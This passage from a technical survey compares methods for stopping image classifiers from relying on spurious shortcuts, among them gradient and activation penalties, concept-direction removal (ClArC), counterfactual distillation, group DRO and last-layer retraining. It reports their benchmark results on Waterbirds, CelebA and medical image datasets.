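The noise corrupts each irrelevant input separately, but a model can average over all 990 of them, which cancels most of the noise. Images can have even more irrelevant inputs, since a mask that covers the background of a photograph contains tens of thousands of pixels.

The proof fixes the noise variance at 1, but stronger noise would increase the core weight. With variance σ², that weight becomes K/(K + D/σ²), so at D = 990 a variance of 99 would restore it to one half. Noise that strong may cause other problems in a real network.

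The result also applies only to random noise. A worst-case change moves all the irrelevant inputs in the same direction, so their effects don't average out. In the example with 990 irrelevant inputs, random noise shifts the output by about 0.03, while a worst-case change of 1 in each input shifts it by 0.99. PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex therefore don't have this weakness, but Heo and colleagues say they may estimate the maximum badly in high dimensions.

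Results on ISIC suggest that PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex networks still use the patches in benign images to some degree, even though both were trained on changes to exactly those pixels. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches with the average colour, accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD-Ex and from 98.5% to 81.6% for IBP-Ex. The size of the gap between the two networks is uncertain because the results after painting varied by about 17 points between runs.

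### Combining the two approaches

Heo and colleagues also add the gradient penalty to the loss of PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex. To explain why this helps, they measured gradients on their own, harder version of Decoy-MNIST, in which the decoy fills half of the image and every decoy pixel reveals the label. For each network, they recorded the typical gradient size in the decoy half and its ratio to the gradient size in the digit half.

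| Training | Gradient in the decoy half | Ratio to the digit half |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 |
| IBP-Ex | 6.7 | 0.05 |

The gradient penalty made the decoy's gradient nearly 3,000 times smaller than IBP-Ex did, but the decoy mattered more relative to the digit because the penalty had suppressed the network's response to everything. A network can lower this penalty by becoming less sensitive overall, since the loss of Ross and colleagues does not compare marked pixels with unmarked ones. The losses of Rao and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the largest attribution or by the total. IBP-Ex kept the response to the digit strong but left some response to the decoy. The combined training lowered both the decoy's gradient and its importance relative to the digit, and the combinations were generally the most accurate methods in the benchmark of Heo and colleagues.

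### Computing costs

Minimising a gradient by gradient descent requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which takes extra time and memory at every step. CDEP and the activation penalty avoid this because both use quantities from the forward pass. PGD-Ex is also slow, because each step of its search requires another pass through the network.

The table gives training time as a multiple of ordinary training. The figures for Decoy-MNIST come from Rieger and colleagues, those for ISIC from Heo and colleagues, and those for ResNet-18 and VGG-16 from Zhang and colleagues. Every column except ISIC is calculated from published running times or speeds.

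| Method | Decoy-MNIST | ISIC, small network | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| CDEP | 3.6 | – | – | – |
| Influence functions | – | – | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Activation penalty | – | – | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| PGD-Ex | – | 4.9 | – | – |
| IBP-Ex | – | 2.2 | – | – |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | – | 7.0 | – | – |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | – | 3.5 | – | – |

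CDEP was slower than the gradient penalty on Decoy-MNIST and used more memory, although Rieger and colleagues present it as the more efficient method. It is more efficient when a developer freezes the early layers of a large pretrained network, as Rieger and colleagues did on ISIC, because it then needs no gradients for those layers. Memory can matter more than time. On VGG-16, the gradient penalty raised memory use from 4.4 to 9.7 gigabytes. On DenseNet-121, the influence version ran out of memory with batches of 16 images, so Zhang and colleagues used batches of 8.

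Rao and colleagues found that penalising attributions at a middle layer instead of at the input made training 1.7 times faster, with about the same effect on where the input attributions fell. Perturbation training has no equally simple way to shorten training. IBP-Ex takes less than half the time of PGD-Ex on the small ISIC network, but PGD-Ex is the only option of the two for training a large network on altered pixels.

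## Constraints on internal concepts and on counterfactual images

A feature mask cannot separate gender from a face in CelebA. A colour cast on a tissue slide is just as hard to mask because it tints every pixel, including the cells a pathologist would look at. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise uses "woman/not woman" as an example of a concept that a network can encode across the whole image.

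Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, tested a pixel mask against a shortcut that affects the whole image. They brightened some hand X-rays from a single age class, so that a network estimating bone age could use brightness as a shortcut. Then they fine-tuned the network with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues and a mask covering the whole image. On test images that were all brightened, VGG-16 scored 49.8%, the same as without the penalty. This makes sense, because a penalty on every pixel does not steer the network away from brightness and toward bones.

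People can judge whether an image contains the shortcut, or whether an altered image still belongs to its original class. Either judgement can constrain training.

### Finding the shortcut's direction in a hidden layer

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) to test how a trained network responds to a concept that people specify through example images. A hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers a(x), its activations, and the remaining layers, called the head, compute the class scores from them. The method assumes that adding the concept to any image moves the activations in roughly the same direction. For a shortcut, a developer can find that direction as follows:

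1. Pick one class that has images with and without the shortcut, such as the non-blond people in CelebA.
2. Label each image t = 1 if the shortcut is present and t = 0 if it is absent. For gender, it doesn't matter which value counts as present.
3. Run the images through the network and record the activations at the chosen layer.
4. Subtract the mean activation of the images without the shortcut from the mean of those with it, and scale the result to length 1.

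Dreyer and colleagues write the last step as a covariance, with bars for averages:

$$v \;\propto\; \sum_{x,t}\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\,(t-\bar t)$$

With yes-or-no labels this points in the same direction as the difference of means.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that only one class is used because the shortcut is correlated with the core feature. Suppose each is +1 or −1, each has its own axis in the hidden layer, and they agree in 95% of the images in two equally large classes. Across both classes, images with the shortcut have an average core value of +0.9, and images without it have an average of −0.9. The difference of means then points 42 degrees away from the shortcut's axis, and removing that direction would remove much of the core feature. Within one class, the core value is the same for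 all images, so it cancels out of the difference.

Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and used its weights as the direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that this direction can be wrong because the weights also adapt to noise. For example, if the shortcut adds 1 to the first of two activations, and both carry equally large noise with a correlation of 0.8, the best linear classifier subtracts 0.8 times the second activation from the first to cancel the shared noise. Its weights therefore point along (1, −0.8), even though the shortcut doesn't affect the second activation. The difference between the means of the two sets gives the correct direction, (1, 0).

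Dreyer and colleagues checked this on VGG-16 by adding artificial shortcuts to images and measuring the direction in which the activations moved. The cosine similarity to the measured direction, which is 1 for a perfect match, was above 0.9 for the covariance formula and below 0.6 for the linear classifiers.

### Removing the direction

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, use the direction in a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts a layer that replaces every activation vector a with

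$$a' = (I - vv^{T})\,a + vv^{T}z$$

Here I is the identity matrix and z is a reference point, normally the mean activation of images without the shortcut. The first term removes the part of a along v, and the second replaces it with a fixed value. Every image then has the same amount of the shortcut, and in the simplest case the model needs no retraining.

The logistic classifier from the previous section, with weight 1 on the core feature and 3 on the shortcut, shows when this works. Suppose its input is a hidden layer with two activations. A core feature of strength c moves them along u = (1, 0), and a shortcut of strength s moves them along v. The head has weights (1, 3), and z is at the origin. If v = (0, 1), the two directions are orthogonal, so the projection turns (c, s) into (c, 0). The score is then c, which has the right sign for every group.

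Now let v = (0.6, 0.8), which is 53 degrees from u. The shortcut still contributes 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3 to the score, so the original classifier behaves as before. But the projection also removes the part of u that lies along v:

$$(I-vv^{T})\,u = u - 0.6\,v = (0.64,\,-0.48)$$

The head gives this vector a score of 0.64 − 3 × 0.48 = −0.8.

| Core c | Shortcut s | Original score | After projection, orthogonal | After projection, 53 degrees |
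|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 1 | −0.8 |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | −1 | 0.8 |

The shortcut no longer affects the score in either case, but at 53 degrees the classifier gets every example wrong. Retraining the head, for instance to weights (1, −0.75), fixes this but cannot restore the lost signal. The distance between the classes has shrunk from 2 to 1.6, while the noise at right angles to v is unchanged. At 16 degrees, the distance would be only 0.56. Anders and colleagues themselves call it a "strong assumption" that all other concepts are orthogonal to v.

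The reference point can cause errors too. In the orthogonal case, placing z at a shortcut value of −1 would subtract 3 from every score, and the classifier would label everything negative. Anders and colleagues considered an artifact that occurs in only one class and a classifier that already handles clean images correctly, so the mean of the clean images was a safe reference point. Gender has no clean value, so Delzer and Bender pick one of the two arbitrarily and note that the head may then need retraining.

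### Penalising the response to the direction

RR-ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues developed, leaves the activations alone and fine-tunes the head f̃ with an additional loss term:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{cross\text{-}entropy}} + \lambda\left(\nabla_{a}\tilde f(a(x))\cdot v\right)^{2}$$

The product in brackets is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along v. Penalizing it applies the earlier gradient penalty to one direction in a hidden layer rather than to marked pixels. The developer has to freeze the layers up to that layer, or training could move the shortcut to another direction that the penalty doesn't cover.

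In the 53-degree example, the penalty starts at 3² = 9. It is zero for the weights (1, −0.75), which give the core feature an effect of 1 and the shortcut none. For a linear head, a penalty of zero allows exactly the same classifiers as P-ClArC with a retrained head, so both methods lose the same signal. RR-ClArC has the advantage of including the retraining. As with pixels, a zero gradient at the training points does not guarantee that a head with several layers ignores the shortcut.

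A developer can also restrict the penalty to certain classes. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to ImageNet photographs of tench, a fish. Digits are a shortcut for "tench" but useful for recognising "digital clock". P-ClArC removed them for all classes, which lowered accuracy on the classes that need them, whereas RR-ClArC could penalise the tench score alone.

The table gives their results for VGG-16, with accuracy on clean test images before the slash and accuracy on images containing the shortcut after it. The ISIC shortcut is a hidden message in the lowest bits of the pixel values. The CelebA shortcut is a collar, which rarely appears with blond hair.

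| Shortcut | Ordinary training | Pixel gradient penalty | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, hand X-rays | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Hidden message, ISIC | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| Timestamp, ImageNet | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| Collar, CelebA | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

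The pixel penalty nearly matches RR-ClArC on collars but not on timestamps, although both have a location in the image. P-ClArC is erratic. It ruined accuracy on clean faces here, and on ISIC it cut the clean accuracy of another network, EfficientNet-B0, from 84.2% to 19.7%. Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned the networks before inserting the projection but not afterwards, so the cause may be that the head misclassifies the projected activations, as in the example above. RR-ClArC also lowered EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy, to 78.7%. Dreyer and colleagues expect such losses where the shortcut's direction overlaps with useful ones.

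For both methods, the annotator marks whether each image contains the shortcut. Combined with the class, this gives the kind of group label that group DRO uses. But ClArC needs these annotations only for a representative sample from one class, and uses them to constrain what the network may respond to. On ISIC, where one group is empty, benign lesions with and without patches would be enough. If every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, no single class would contain both backgrounds, and the method could not isolate the direction. As with masks, somebody has to know the shortcut first, although software that clusters heatmaps can sometimes suggest the labels.

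### Asking people about altered images

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) is meant for cases where nobody has identified the shortcut. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, developed it while working on follicles, the structures in the ovary that contain egg cells. Toxicologists count "primordial" and "growing" follicles in rat tissue and distinguish them by the layers of cells around the egg. Heatmaps suggested that a network was not using these layers but did not show what it used instead. Counterfactual images, which are changed just enough for the network to assign them to another class, showed that enlarging a primordial follicle was enough to make the network classify it as growing.

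CFKD turns such images into training data. A generator alters an image x of class y until the network predicts the other class. A person then compares both versions and decides whether the class has really changed. If it has not, the counterfactual is false, and the altered image goes into the training set with its original label y. The developer retrains the network on the enlarged set and can repeat the procedure with new counterfactuals.

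In the logistic example, a waterbird on water has a score of 4. Swapping only the bird lowers the score to 2, which leaves the prediction the same, but swapping only the background lowers it to −2, which changes the prediction. The generator will therefore tend to change the background, and the annotator, who still sees a waterbird, adds a waterbird on land to the training set. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect on CelebA, where altering a blond woman sometimes produces a blond man. These images add new members to the minority group, while reweighting only gives more weight to existing ones.

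The generator has to keep the images realistic, because following the gradient at the pixels would usually add faint noise that flips the prediction without any visible change. Bender and colleagues searched the inputs of a generative model that they had trained on the images. They continued until the network was 80% confident of the new class, because an image right on the decision boundary would hardly move the boundary. Their 2023 version also kept the true counterfactuals, labeled with their new class. Delzer and Bender discard these because they typically fall into groups that are already large.

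A developer can also use the verdicts to decide which round produced the best network. Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals, generated from validation images, that the annotator accepts as real changes of class:

$$\mathrm{ACC}_{\mathrm{feedback}} = \frac{N_{\mathrm{correct}}}{N_{\mathrm{total}}}$$

In one of the 2023 tests on CelebA, the brightness of the whole photograph always matched the hair colour. As accuracy on unbiased test images rose, feedback accuracy also rose, but ordinary validation accuracy fell.

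People judged few of the counterfactuals in these experiments. For the follicles, a human judged three rounds of 100, after which the counterfactuals changed the cell layers and not the size. However, there was no unbiased test set to measure the improvement. On CelebA, Bender and colleagues used 500 counterfactuals per round for up to twelve rounds. In most runs, an "oracle" network trained on unbiased data was used in place of a person. They concede that a developer who had such data should train on it instead.

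The 2025 comparison also relies mostly on an oracle. Bender and colleagues report the average of the four group accuracies, which is more lenient than worst-group accuracy. The first three datasets below had 1,000 images each and a correlation setting of 0.96. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue slides in which the shortcut is the hospital's scanner and staining.

| Method | Smiling, copyright tag | Blond hair, gender | Camelyon17, hospital | Follicles, size |
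|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Group DRO | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| P-ClArC | 65.9 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| CFKD | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

Bender and colleagues say that this comparison put CFKD at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect group labels. But CFKD received feedback from a network trained on data without the shortcut, which arguably helped more. The 1.6-point lead over last-layer retraining on blond hair is too small to be strong evidence either way.

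Some evidence suggests that ordinary annotators would be good enough. On a simple artificial dataset of grey squares, a human teacher also improved the network, though less than the oracle did, while random verdicts reduced its accuracy to chance. Feature masks also worked, with a program accepting a counterfactual if more of the change fell inside the core region than outside it. A mask can therefore replace the person when the core feature has a location.

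Correct verdicts don't help if the generator never changes the shortcut. On Camelyon17, CFKD reached 78.7% with the generator Bender and colleagues recommend, but between 48.4% and 55.3% with three others, no better than ordinary training. They attribute the lower scores to generators that tend to change features covering few pixels, fail to converge, or keep producing the same change.

The annotator needs to know the class but not the shortcut. Almost anyone can judge hair colour, but judging follicles requires a trained specialist. Each round of CFKD also produces new images that somebody has to judge, whereas group labels stay valid no matter how often the developer retrains the model.

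## Training with group labels by group DRO and last-layer retraining

Group DRO uses group labels throughout training, while last-layer retraining needs them only to refit the final layer.

### The group DRO objective

DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst of several possible test distributions. Sagawa and colleagues let the test distribution be any mixture of the groups, so it could consist mostly of waterbirds on land. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when the mixture contains only the group with the highest loss. The objective therefore reduces to a maximum over groups:

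$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. Each group's loss is an average over its members, so the group of 56 waterbirds on land counts as much as the group of 3,498 landbirds on land.

An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group had the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and changes the weights gradually. With small batches of images, one step works like this:

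1. Compute the average loss ℓ_g of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by an exponential of its loss, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted sum of the group losses.

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\,e^{\eta_q \ell_{g'}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla_\theta \ell_g$$

The constants η_q and η_θ are step sizes. Suppose all four Waterbirds groups start with a weight of 0.25, η_q is 1, and the network relies on the background, which gives the losses below.

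| Group | Loss | Exponential of the loss | New weight | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 2.226 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 1.350 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

In ERM, a group's weight is its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land contribute about 9% of the total loss in this example. After one group DRO update they contribute about 75%, and the next gradient step mostly improves the network on them. As their loss falls, other groups gain weight. A step size of 1 is large, and with a step size of 0.1, reaching these weights would take ten updates at the same losses.

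The extra arithmetic adds less than 5% to the running time. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that, for convex losses, the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the proof doesn't cover the networks they trained.

### Why group DRO needs regularisation

Group DRO stops having any effect once the network fits every training example. All the group losses are then close to zero, so the weights stop changing and the gradients vanish. A network with zero loss on every image minimises both the average loss and the worst group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA with both ERM and group DRO under standard settings.

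Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, use a linear classifier to show how a model can memorize minority examples. Each example has a core feature, a shortcut that the classifier learns faster, and 1,200 features of random noise. When there are more noise features than training examples, some combination of noise can identify almost any example. The classifier uses the shortcut for the majority and the noise for the minority, and so classifies the whole training set correctly. It misclassifies new minority examples because their noise is different. A ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million parameters and the Waterbirds training set has only 4,795 images, so the network has ample capacity to memorize minority examples too.

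Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly. They either raised the penalty on large weights (by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds and 1,000 on CelebA) or stopped training after one pass through the data. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of group DRO on training and test images.

| Setting | Waterbirds, training | Waterbirds, test | CelebA, training | CelebA, test |
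|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 76.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| One pass | 74.2% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Regularisation without group DRO lowers worst-group accuracy. Under the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's *training* images correctly on Waterbirds. When a network can't fit every image, misclassifying the smallest group adds the least to the average loss. Group DRO prevents this because the smallest group can dominate its objective.

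*Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) later found the same dependence. Group DRO's score on CelebA rose from 42.0% to 85.4% when the weight penalty was raised from the default to 0.1. The paper's own method reached 86.1% with the default penalty, so a strong penalty may not be the only solution. However, its average accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 94.8% for group DRO.

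Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise worse than large ones. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term to each group's loss that is larger for small groups:

$$\min_\theta \max_g\left\{\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

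With C = 2, the best value in the search on Waterbirds, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the landbirds on land. The smallest group therefore counts as the worst group for longer and gets more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 images. A wider search over penalties, stopping times and C gave 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, the figures that later papers usually quote for group DRO.

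### Balancing the groups instead

A developer with group labels could also simply balance the groups. Reweighting draws images so that every group appears equally often in each batch, which means repeating images from the smaller groups. Subsampling discards images until every group matches the smallest in size, which leaves 224 training images on Waterbirds and 5,548 on CelebA.

Fixed weights can't always replace the changing weights of group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO when the loss is convex. For non-convex losses, they give a counterexample with two data points. Group DRO finds a model for which the higher of the two losses is 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of the points.

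In practice the difference on the image benchmarks is small. Idrissi and colleagues tested every method with 50 random hyperparameter settings and ran each five times. They also tested the methods with only a weak weight penalty and no early stopping. The last column below shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each method lost under these restrictions, averaged over two image and two text datasets.

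| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Loss without strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 9.4 |
| Reweighting | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 10.3 |

The most striking row is ERM. In the search by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO beat ERM by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. Here it leads by less than 2 and about 7. Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes, and this seems to have helped ERM far more than group DRO. (They chose every model, including ERM, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.)

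Subsampling hardly needs regularisation, and Idrissi and colleagues explain this with a result about linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Only the examples nearest to that boundary determine where it lies, so giving an example more weight does not change the final boundary, although removing examples can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, a 2022 theoretical paper, proves for such classifiers that balancing the groups lowers the worst group's error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. A large group contains more of these extremes, so it influences the boundary more.

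Repeating rare images also makes them easier to memorise. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the two *classes* of CelebA by sampling images of blond people more often. During long training, worst-group accuracy collapsed to about the level reached without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the blond men, whose few photographs the network saw repeatedly. Stopping training at the right moment seemed to prevent the collapse.

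Group DRO did justify its extra complexity on MultiNLI, a text task in which negation words are a shortcut for "contradiction". It reached 78.0%, against 69.6% for reweighting and 68.9% for subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this shortcut is so weak, with only a small share of the sentences containing a negation, that completely balancing the groups does more harm than good.

For images, I would not read the strong result of subsampling as proof that 224 photographs are enough to learn what waterbirds look like.

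The network had already trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs, including many of birds, so most of it may not need correction.

### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues put this idea into practice with last-layer retraining, which they call deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM, without group labels.
2. Take held-out images with group labels. Keep all the images of the smallest group and draw equally many from each of the others.
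3. Run these images through the network, record their features e(x), and discard the old final layer.
4. Fit a new final layer by logistic regression.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the resulting weights.

The fit in step 4 minimises the following loss over the balanced set D̂, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero:

$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat D}\ell\big(W e(x)+b,\;y\big)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1$$

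The penalty is necessary because the balanced set D̂ is small compared with the 2,048 features a ResNet-50 produces. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so D̂ contains 532 images. On CelebA, it contains 728.

The logistic classifier from the earlier sections, with a weight of 1 on the core feature and 3 on the shortcut, shows why balance matters. When all four combinations of core feature and shortcut are equally common, changing the sign of the shortcut's weight leaves the average loss unchanged. Because the loss is convex and zero is halfway between a weight and its negative, a shortcut weight of zero gives a loss at least as low as either, and it is the best value once the penalty is added.

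Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on held-out images works much better than refitting it on the training images. A likely reason is that the network has memorised the training images, including the minority ones, so their features are easier to classify than those of new images.

With a ResNet-50, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. It has one setting to tune, the penalty strength λ. Once the features are stored, a single graphics card can refit the last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes, whereas group DRO requires retraining the whole network to try each setting.

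### Does ordinary training learn the core feature?

DFR can work only if ERM has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) argued that group DRO outperforms ERM because it promotes the learning of robust features. If so, a network trained by group DRO should still outperform one trained by ERM after the last layer of each is retrained.

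In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared ERM and group DRO before and after refitting the last layer of both on the same kind of balanced data. On Waterbirds, refitting raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no group-robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. On nearly every dataset, refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal.

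The same experiments help explain why regularisation is needed. Group DRO networks that had trained for too long did badly, but retraining the last layer repaired many of them. On CelebA, ERM with no weight penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the penalty strengths before the last layer was retrained and the highest afterwards. Long training and weak penalties therefore seem mainly to damage how the network weights its features, while leaving the core feature available.

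Waterbirds, however, is a weak test of how a training method affects the features a network learns. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% by fitting only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, without first training the network on Waterbirds. ERM and group DRO start from these pretrained features, so it is not surprising that they end up with similar ones. CelebA is more informative because training on it improved the features of every network tested, and the methods still performed similarly there after the last layer was refitted.

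### When refitting is not enough

Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers represent the core feature well enough, and this depends on how strong the shortcut is. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the shortcut, and whose bottom half showed a harder core feature. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images, retraining recovered the core feature almost perfectly. When they always agreed, retraining still worked if the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a small colour photograph of a car or truck, apparently because the digit was so much easier to learn that the network learned too little about the vehicles.

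Pretraining also matters. Izmailov and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained from random initial weights was not competitive on Waterbirds, even after a refit. The disadvantage was much smaller on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images.

A network can also compute the core feature in an early layer and lose it later. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fit the new classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Like DFR, this method takes little compute, but it doesn't assume that the last layer retains every useful feature.

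Retraining the last layer sometimes only partly changes which features a network relies on. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture more than by shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on images with altered textures, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images raised the share to 81.4%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs was lower, at 60.3% compared with 65.1% for last-layer retraining.

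Delzer and Bender provide more recent evidence that the features themselves can be the problem. On most of their datasets, group DRO improved the average of the group accuracies more than DFR did, although it took longer to train. On one version of their artificial grey squares, however, group DRO corrected only about half of the minority examples and made the network less accurate on the majority.

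### Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table lists worst-group accuracies for methods that use group labels to fit the network's weights, with ERM for comparison. All the methods except ERM also used group-labeled validation data for tuning.

| Method and source | Network | Group labels used to fit weights | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (Kirichenko and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
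| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | Whole training set | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Subsampling (Idrissi and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | Whole training set | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| DFR (Kirichenko and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| DFR (Izmailov and colleagues) | ConvNeXt Large | Validation set | 97.2% | 92.2% |

DFR outperforms group DRO on Waterbirds partly because of the data it trains on. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, point out that any method that trains on the balanced Waterbirds validation set has an advantage. DFR fits its last layer on that set's 133 images of waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set contains, while group DRO uses them only for tuning. On CelebA, where the validation set gives no such advantage, DFR reached 87.0% in their own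 runs, below the 90.6% they list for group DRO with early stopping.

Small differences on CelebA mean little because the test set contains only 180 blond men. An accuracy of 89% on this group has a sampling error of about 2.3 points, and the 0.6-point difference between group DRO and DFR in the table is equivalent to one photograph.

All these scores are several years old, and recent papers often reprint them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes its group DRO results on both benchmarks from Sagawa and colleagues. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists the same 91.4% and 88.9%, and *SAGE* (2026) lists DFR at 92.9% and 88.3%, the same as in 2022. Agreement between such tables therefore doesn't independently confirm the scores. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*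 (2026) gives slightly different values for group DRO, 90.6% and 89.3%. The group DRO and DFR scores in these papers are also well below those Izmailov and colleagues achieved in 2022 by changing the network.

Larger pretrained networks do well on Waterbirds even without group labels in training. *$A^2$* (2026) tests DINOv2, a family of image networks pretrained without labels. Worst-group accuracy rises from 72.7% with 21 million parameters to 92.8% with 1.1 billion, which is higher than group DRO achieves with a ResNet-50. Cropping every image to its centre raises it further, to 94.9%, because the birds tend to be in the middle and the crop acts as a crude feature mask that needs no human annotation.

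Part of this progress comes from the networks' pretraining data. Izmailov and colleagues note that ImageNet-22k, the larger dataset used to pretrain their best network, includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. One ConvNeXt Large pretrained on it reached 94.0% when only a new last layer was trained, and 94.3% when the rest of the network was also trained on Waterbirds. The researchers advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning.

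Network size helps much less on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks by ERM, without tuning them for the worst group, and none exceeded 51% worst-group accuracy before last-layer retraining. The best reached 92.2% afterwards. Better features help little because blond men are not a new kind of object to recognise, and the bias against labelling men "blond" remains. Group labels therefore still make a large difference here.

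### What group labels leave unspecified

Group labels identify which examples contradict the shortcut, but not which feature the shortcut is. Group DRO and DFR use these labels only to decide how much each example counts. The network must then rely on features that work in all four groups, whether or not those features belong to the task.

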